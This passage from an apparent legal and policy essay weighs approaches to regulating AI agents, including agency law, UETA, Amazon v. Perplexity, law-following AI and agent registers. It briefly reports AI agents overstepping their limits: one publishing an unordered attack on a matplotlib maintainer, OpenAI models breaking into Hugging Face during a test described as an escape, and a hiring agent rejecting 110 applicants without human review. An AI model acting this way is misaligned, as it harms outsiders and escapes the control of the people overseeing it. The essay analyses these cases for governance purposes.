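| What the agent did | Outside system | People affected | Rules that follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote and posted an advert | Job board | Job seekers | Marking of AI-generated text; the job board's terms |
| Collected the applications | Job board, email | 120 applicants | GDPR |
| Ranked the applicants | None | 120 applicants | GDPR limits on automated decisions; the AI Act's high-risk duties, if recruitment is an intended purpose |
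| Sent the invitations | Email, calendar | Ten applicants | Disclosure that an AI agent is writing |

The best argument for the list is that it identifies duties that apply whatever the vendor's manual says. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and are based solely on automated processing, and the GDPR's preamble gives recruitment without human intervention as an example. The agent turned down 110 people without anyone reading their applications, so the firm probably already needs one of the GDPR's exceptions, such as the applicants' explicit consent, a year before the high-risk duties begin.

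Nannini and colleagues propose limiting an agent's access rights outside the language model, because a provider cannot know in advance what the agent will do. If the scaffold lets the agent reach only four systems, the provider can list everything the agent could do to outsiders, whatever plan the model produces. This works well for payments and public posts but badly for an agent that may run any command, because the list would then have a single entry covering whatever the computer can do.

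It also works badly for the ranking, which was not an external action because the script ran inside the firm's own environment. The only visible result was ten ordinary invitations, so whoever drew up the list would have to ask how the agent chose the ten.

A self-assembled OpenClaw agent has no vendor to write the inventory. Each skill's author knows only that skill. The user could list the connected accounts in ten minutes but has no legal reason to do so for private use. The inventory is a way for providers to comply with existing law, so it does not help where nobody has a provider's duties.

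### Agency law

Under the law of agency, a principal authorises an agent to act for them, and what the agent does within that authority binds the principal. The authority can be implied, so someone hired to sell a house may usually order photographs of it. In return, the agent owes the principal loyalty.

Noam Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, uses these ideas in *Governing AI Agents* to explain what can go wrong with software that acts for people. The user has less information than the agent about what it is doing, gives it discretion, and cannot be sure that it serves the user's interests. Firms control human agents through pay, supervision and the threat of a lawsuit. Kolt argues that these methods may work poorly with AI agents, which make opaque decisions at great speed and scale. He calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents visible and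 assign liability for them.

Mark Riedl and Deven Desai compare agency law with computer science in *AI Agents and the Law*, a 2025 conference paper. Both fields have long studied incomplete instructions, and the paper likens an agent's implied authority to the problem of aligning an AI system with what its user really wants. But Riedl and Desai find that computer scientists have paid too little attention to loyalty and to the outsiders who deal with an agent, both central to agency law.

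Agency law works well for the operations manager's instruction to "fill the vacancy by Friday." The instruction reveals little about a product's intended purpose, but it is an ordinary errand. A human assistant who received it would have implied authority to advertise the job, choose among the applicants and invite some of them, and the firm would be responsible for the choice. This analysis does not depend on the vendor's sales page.

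However, software cannot be an agent in the legal sense. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, cites the standard American summary of agency law, under which computer programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". A program can neither owe loyalty nor pay damages. Treating it as an agent could even hurt the people it harms, because a principal is not responsible for everything an agent does. In *Joel v. Morison*, an English case of 1834, the court held that a master was liable for what a servant did on the master's errand, but not for what the servant did on a "frolic" of his own. If a court applied that rule to software, the logistics firm could argue that the deduction for employment gaps was the agent's frolic, leaving the applicants with a claim only against a program that cannot pay.

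Wu avoids this by applying agency law to the company behind the software. A person is then always responsible for the program's acts, and the court only has to decide which person. The agent acts for the user while it carries out the user's task, but if the provider uses the same access for its own project, the provider is acting for itself.

Under this approach, the firm is responsible for the agent's ranking of the applicants. If the vendor also had the agent copy the 120 applications to improve another product, the vendor would be responsible for the copying. The user of a self-assembled agent would be responsible for almost everything it did, because nobody else had set it a task. The operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent whose article attacked the matplotlib maintainer, said he had not ordered the article, but the agent was not carrying out a task for anyone else.

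The approach is less helpful when one act serves two parties. Suppose the vendor earns a commission from certain job boards and the agent prefers those boards. The agent is then working for the firm and earning money for the vendor at the same time. Agency law would treat this as a question of loyalty, and a human agent would normally have to disclose the commission. The AI Act does not require a vendor to disclose it for an agent that is not high-risk.

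Agency law also mostly assigns blame after the event. It gives the applicants someone to sue but does not require anyone to test the scoring script before the agent uses it.

### Contracts made by electronic agents

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model American state law completed in 1999 by a national body of lawyers, includes a rule for contracts made by software acting alone. Every state except New York has adopted it. UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action, or respond to one, without a person reviewing it. Two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew what they had done. The official comments describe the program as its user's tool. They also note that programs may one day act autonomously and not just automatically, and leave it to courts to interpret the definition in light of that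 change.

UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, which has legal force only where a country enacts it. Between the parties to a contract, it attributes an action carried out by an automated system to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure for attributing it. But the other party may not rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if the other party knew or should have known this.

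That exception would not help the customer whose agent sold 100 shares instead of ten, because 100 shares is a normal order and the buyer had no reason to suspect a mistake. *Regulating AI Agents* describes how Anthropic's Claude ran a vending machine at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, where it lost more than $1,000, ordered live fish and gave away a PlayStation 5. If someone had talked the machine into selling a games console for a dollar, the buyer would have had good reason to know that the seller did not want that sale, and so could not insist on it under the model law.

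It is reasonable to hold users to contracts that an agent reached in ways they could not foresee, because they chose to run it and can cap its spending, and the other party usually cannot see whether they approve. This may still seem unfair, especially as the drafters of UETA mainly had simple ordering programs in mind, but the model law's exception covers the most obvious mistakes.

In the hiring example, the firm would have to pay the job board for the advert. If the agent had ordered 300 adverts for one vacancy, the board should have noticed something was wrong. These rules work equally well for a self-assembled agent, because they don't require a provider, a release or an intended purpose. For example, a private user whose OpenClaw agent buys concert tickets must pay for them.

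The rules do nothing for the 110 rejected applicants, who had no contract with the firm.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

In August 2026, a US appeals court had to decide whether a user or an AI company was visiting a website when an agent did the browsing. Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, runs on the user's own computer and has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon for the user. Amazon tried to block the Assistant, sent Perplexity a cease-and-desist letter, and then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law.

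In March 2026, the district judge barred Perplexity from giving users access to Amazon's store through the Assistant, but called it a close question, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western United States, lifted the injunction on 4 August.

The CFAA punishes whoever "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization", so the court had to decide who was doing the accessing. It based its answer on how the software works:

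1. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions, such as which button to press.
4. The Assistant carries them out in the user's browser.

The judges found that Perplexity had not "gained entry" because its servers never contacted Amazon's. They also found that the Assistant itself could not access anything within the meaning of the law, because "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The user accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help. The Californian law defines access more broadly, but the claim under it failed for the same reason (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*).

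The judges also relied on a rule that courts should read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour. Under Amazon's reading, customers who asked the Assistant to shop for them might have been guilty of helping Perplexity break in.

The 2016 case *Facebook v. Power Ventures* seemed to favour Amazon. In it, the same appeals court had held that a company with the permission of Facebook's users also needed Facebook's permission. The judges in the Amazon case said the earlier court had simply assumed that Power Ventures was accessing Facebook's computers, and had discussed only whether it was allowed to.

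The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under the two hacking laws on the evidence so far. It said it was not setting up "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and it left contract and tort claims open. Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

MLex (2026) reports that Amazon asked for a rehearing in August, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against the "rogue actions" of agents. The court refused on 10 September, leaving the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case went back to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon now accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that server evidence contradicts. If the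 accusation concerns which computers contacted Amazon, it threatens the finding the ruling depends on.

Wu accepts the result but objects to the test, because many newer agents run on the provider's servers rather than on the user's machine. The appeals court did not decide whether a provider that controls such an agent could count as the one who gains entry. Under Wu's alternative, an agent doing its user's task has the user's access rights wherever it runs, unless the website shows that the provider used the visit for its own purposes.

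The table compares how the approaches apply when a shopper has a valid account on a website but the website's owner has told the agent's provider to stay away.

| Situation | District court, March 2026 | Appeals court, August 2026 | Wu's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent shops for the user in the user's browser | The provider needs the website's permission | The user accesses the site | The provider shares the user's rights |
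| The agent shops for the user from the provider's servers | The provider needs the website's permission | Left open | The provider shares the user's rights |
| During the visit, the provider's servers also collect prices for its own product | The provider needs the website's permission | Left open | The provider is responsible for its own access |

Wu's test is better suited to agents, because a provider can satisfy the appeals court by moving some of its software onto the user's computer without changing what the agent does. WSGR Data Advisor already advises companies to avoid direct connections between their servers and the websites their agents use. But Wu's test is harder to apply, because the website never sees what the user asked for. Wu replies that the website can examine the requests reaching its servers and obtain the rest during the lawsuit.

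If a job board in California banned AI agents and the office agent posted the advert anyway, the result would depend on where the agent ran. If it ran in the manager's browser, the firm would be in the position of Amazon's customers. If it ran on the vendor's servers, the case would raise the question the court left open. A self-assembled OpenClaw agent fits the ruling almost exactly, because it runs on the user's computer and the volunteers who wrote it never contact the website.

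The user then bears whatever risk remains. Eric Goldman, a law professor commenting on the case in McCarthy's post, asks whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's customers. Amazon's terms let it close the accounts of people who use agents in breach of those terms, though Wu found no sign in the court record that it had done so. Amazon has instead blocked Muse, an assistant that Meta launched in September. Constantin reports that people who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a message saying that an unauthorised AI agent violated the conditions customers had agreed to.

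The judges' view of the Assistant as the user's tool resembles the Commission's reading of a deployer's authority, under which a firm uses an agent by deciding to run it. But the American ruling concerns one verb in an anti-hacking law, and it does not settle who is responsible for what the agent does after it gains access to a system.

### Duties on the agent itself

In their 2025 article *Law-Following AI*, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose placing legal duties directly on AI agents, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. Developers would have to design these agents to obey a broad set of laws, including the core of criminal and constitutional law, and to refuse illegal orders from their users. Older proposals of this kind required programmers to translate each law into code. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this is no longer necessary, because language models can read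 and reason about laws as written.

They also point to a gap in current law. Many offences require intent, and an agent might do something that would be a crime if a human did it, even though no human intended it. Wu would look for intent in the user who set the task, which works if the user wanted the result but not if the agent broke the law to carry out a harmless request. A duty on the agent would at least make that conduct unlawful, so that courts and regulators could ask why the agent's maker or user had not prevented it.

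The proposal would place the consequences of a breach on the people who build and run agents, for example through a rule that an authority may use only agents that follow the law. The duty would then work as a design standard, much as a limit on a forklift's speed constrains its manufacturer. This answers the objection that the duty would be empty because software has no money to pay a fine and does not fear prison.

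O'Keefe and colleagues would give the agent duties without rights, and it would not become a legal person. In 2017, by contrast, the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts opposed that idea in an open letter a year later, partly because it could shield manufacturers.

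Supporters of personhood can reasonably compare agents to companies, which are legal persons that own property and can be sued. An agent with its own assets or insurance could pay its victims without anyone having to prove which human was at fault. But if the law did not require enough insurance, a vendor could put each agent into a legal entity with no assets and leave the losses with the victims. Desai and Riedl also reject personhood, arguing that humans are responsible for what their agents do.

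In the hiring example, a law-following agent might have prevented the harm. EU equal-treatment law allows an apparently neutral criterion that puts women at a particular disadvantage only if the criterion is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. An agent that checked its script against this rule could have dropped the deduction for employment gaps or asked the manager about it before anyone missed an interview. No other proposal in this section would reliably have led to either step. But judges might disagree about whether the deduction was justified, and an agent that stopped at every such doubt would be of little use.

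Almost everything about a self-assembled agent depends on its model, and the user can pick another one, as MJ Rathbun's operator did. The owner of an open-weight model can train it to refuse less. Laboratories also reduce refusals for testing, as OpenAI did before the July test in which its models broke into Hugging Face. Testers probably need an exemption for this work, but the duty to follow the law would then not have covered the most serious escape of 2026.

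### Identifiers and registers

Alan Chan and colleagues focus on the people who encounter an agent. Their paper *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), the identifier belongs to a particular instance of a system, such as one user's session, and can lead to further information, such as earlier incidents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds ways to bind an agent's actions to a person or company. If a register held that link, an identifier would work like a car's number plate, which tells a passer-by little but lets the police find the owner.

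The incidents of 2026 are the best argument for this. Scott Shambaugh could not tell who was running the agent that attacked him, and its operator later came forward only anonymously. The German wiki's administrators could not tell whose agents were posting there. In both cases, an identifier could have shown who was running the agent, whether or not it was on the market or high-risk, and however many subagents it had started.

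People who want to hide will not register, and MJ Rathbun's operator probably would not have. Chan and colleagues' proposal can still work without catching every anonymous agent if websites distrust agents that lack an identifier or refuse them entry. But websites would have to tell agents from people, and Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself while browsing.

Identifiers would also help large platforms exclude competitors. Wu notes that Amazon's own agent, "Buy for Me", makes purchases on other retailers' websites, while Amazon tries to keep other companies' agents off its site. Reliable identifiers would let it block rivals' agents much more precisely. Legislators could reduce this risk by requiring large platforms to treat identified agents equally, but they would then have to decide when a platform may refuse an agent for safety reasons.

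Some of this is happening without legislation. JPMorgan Chase's terms already require customers' agents to identify themselves. Wu describes a standard, built by OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, that lets agents buy from participating merchants. Such arrangements cover only those who join them, but a public register would also need a shared standard.

In the hiring example, the job board and the ten people invited would see an identifier that led to the logistics firm. All three subagents could use the same identifier, since the firm is responsible for each. The 110 others would not see the identifier, because the agent never wrote to them. The duty would reach them only if it covered decisions as well as messages, as Colorado's requirement to notify rejected applicants does.

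For a self-assembled agent, registration would do more than the AI Act now does, because the register would include private users, who are exempt from a deployer's duties. Listing these users is also its main drawback, because someone who uses an agent to ask about an illness or to criticise a government may have good reasons to stay anonymous. A secure register that revealed names only on a court's order would protect most of them.

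### The case for interpretation and guidance

Many lawyers think agents need no new legal category. Nannini and colleagues describe the absence of the term "agent" from the AI Act as deliberate, because the legislators wanted definitions that would not need updating whenever the technology changed. The legislators based duties on what an AI system is used for. On this view, an agent that ranks job applicants should be subject to the same duties as any other software that does so, and a special definition would only create a new boundary to argue about.

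The first version of California's bill on agents covered only "stochastic" systems that could leave their own network. That would have excluded some obvious agents, and legislators rewrote it within months. UETA has lasted since 1999 partly because its drafters defined "electronic agent" broadly and left the rest to the courts.

Amazon v. Perplexity suggests that courts can do this work. The judges acknowledged that there was hardly any case law on responsibility for AI agents and decided the case on the ordinary meaning of "access". McCarthy, who had called the district court's decision "shockingly poor", thinks they replaced a bad precedent with a better one. The judges also kept the ruling narrow enough for later courts to reach a different result on different facts. A legislature writing a rule for browser agents in March would have had to guess how agents would work in September.

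Guidance can be issued even faster. When Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026, the AI Office had published nothing specifically about agents. Within about three months, the Commission had proposed treating cooperating agents as one system and had told providers to make agents disclose for whom they act, which is much of what an identifier would do. The Commission has also promised guidelines on substantial modification and on the supply chain. It could use these guidelines, without amending the Act, to adopt Schnurr's idea of periodic reassessment or to explain when a single task given to a general agent changes the agent's purpose.

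Technical standards can fill in the details. According to Nannini and colleagues, the draft standard on risk management requires providers to take a system's autonomy and adaptiveness into account, and the draft on cybersecurity treats open-ended code execution as a risk. Providers that follow the finished standards will be presumed to comply with the law, which will give them a strong practical reason to limit what agents may do.

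Someone who prefers interpreting existing law to passing new legislation can accept more than half of the proposals that start from the agent's acts. The inventory is a method for applying existing law, and agency law and UETA are already law. Only duties on the agent itself and a compulsory register would clearly need new legislation.

*Regulating AI Agents* argues against relying on interpretation. It finds the Act's assumptions of bounded systems, stable risks and clearly divided roles "brittle" when applied to agents. It concludes that policymakers will need to change course soon, and criticises rules that rely on companies disclosing information to one another when responsibility is spread among many of them.

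It also questions whether occasional checks by regulators are enough for systems that act continuously. Two of its three authors work with The Future Society, a think tank that predicted in an earlier report that the technical standards would probably "fail to fully address risks from agents".

The criticism is mostly a prediction, since the high-risk duties have not yet applied to anyone. Defenders of the Act can reasonably ask to see the rules fail before replacing them. But waiting also has drawbacks, because legislators took most of a year to agree on the 2026 amendment, and agents will have changed again by the time a court decides the first recruitment cases.

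The Commission also cannot use interpretation to override clear text. It can explain what "authority" means, but it cannot give a private user a deployer's duties, because Articles 2(10) and 3(4) expressly exempt personal use. Its rule that agents must name the person behind them already goes beyond the wording of Article 50(1). If the EU wants the operator of an agent like MJ Rathbun to be identifiable, the Parliament and the Council will probably have to legislate.
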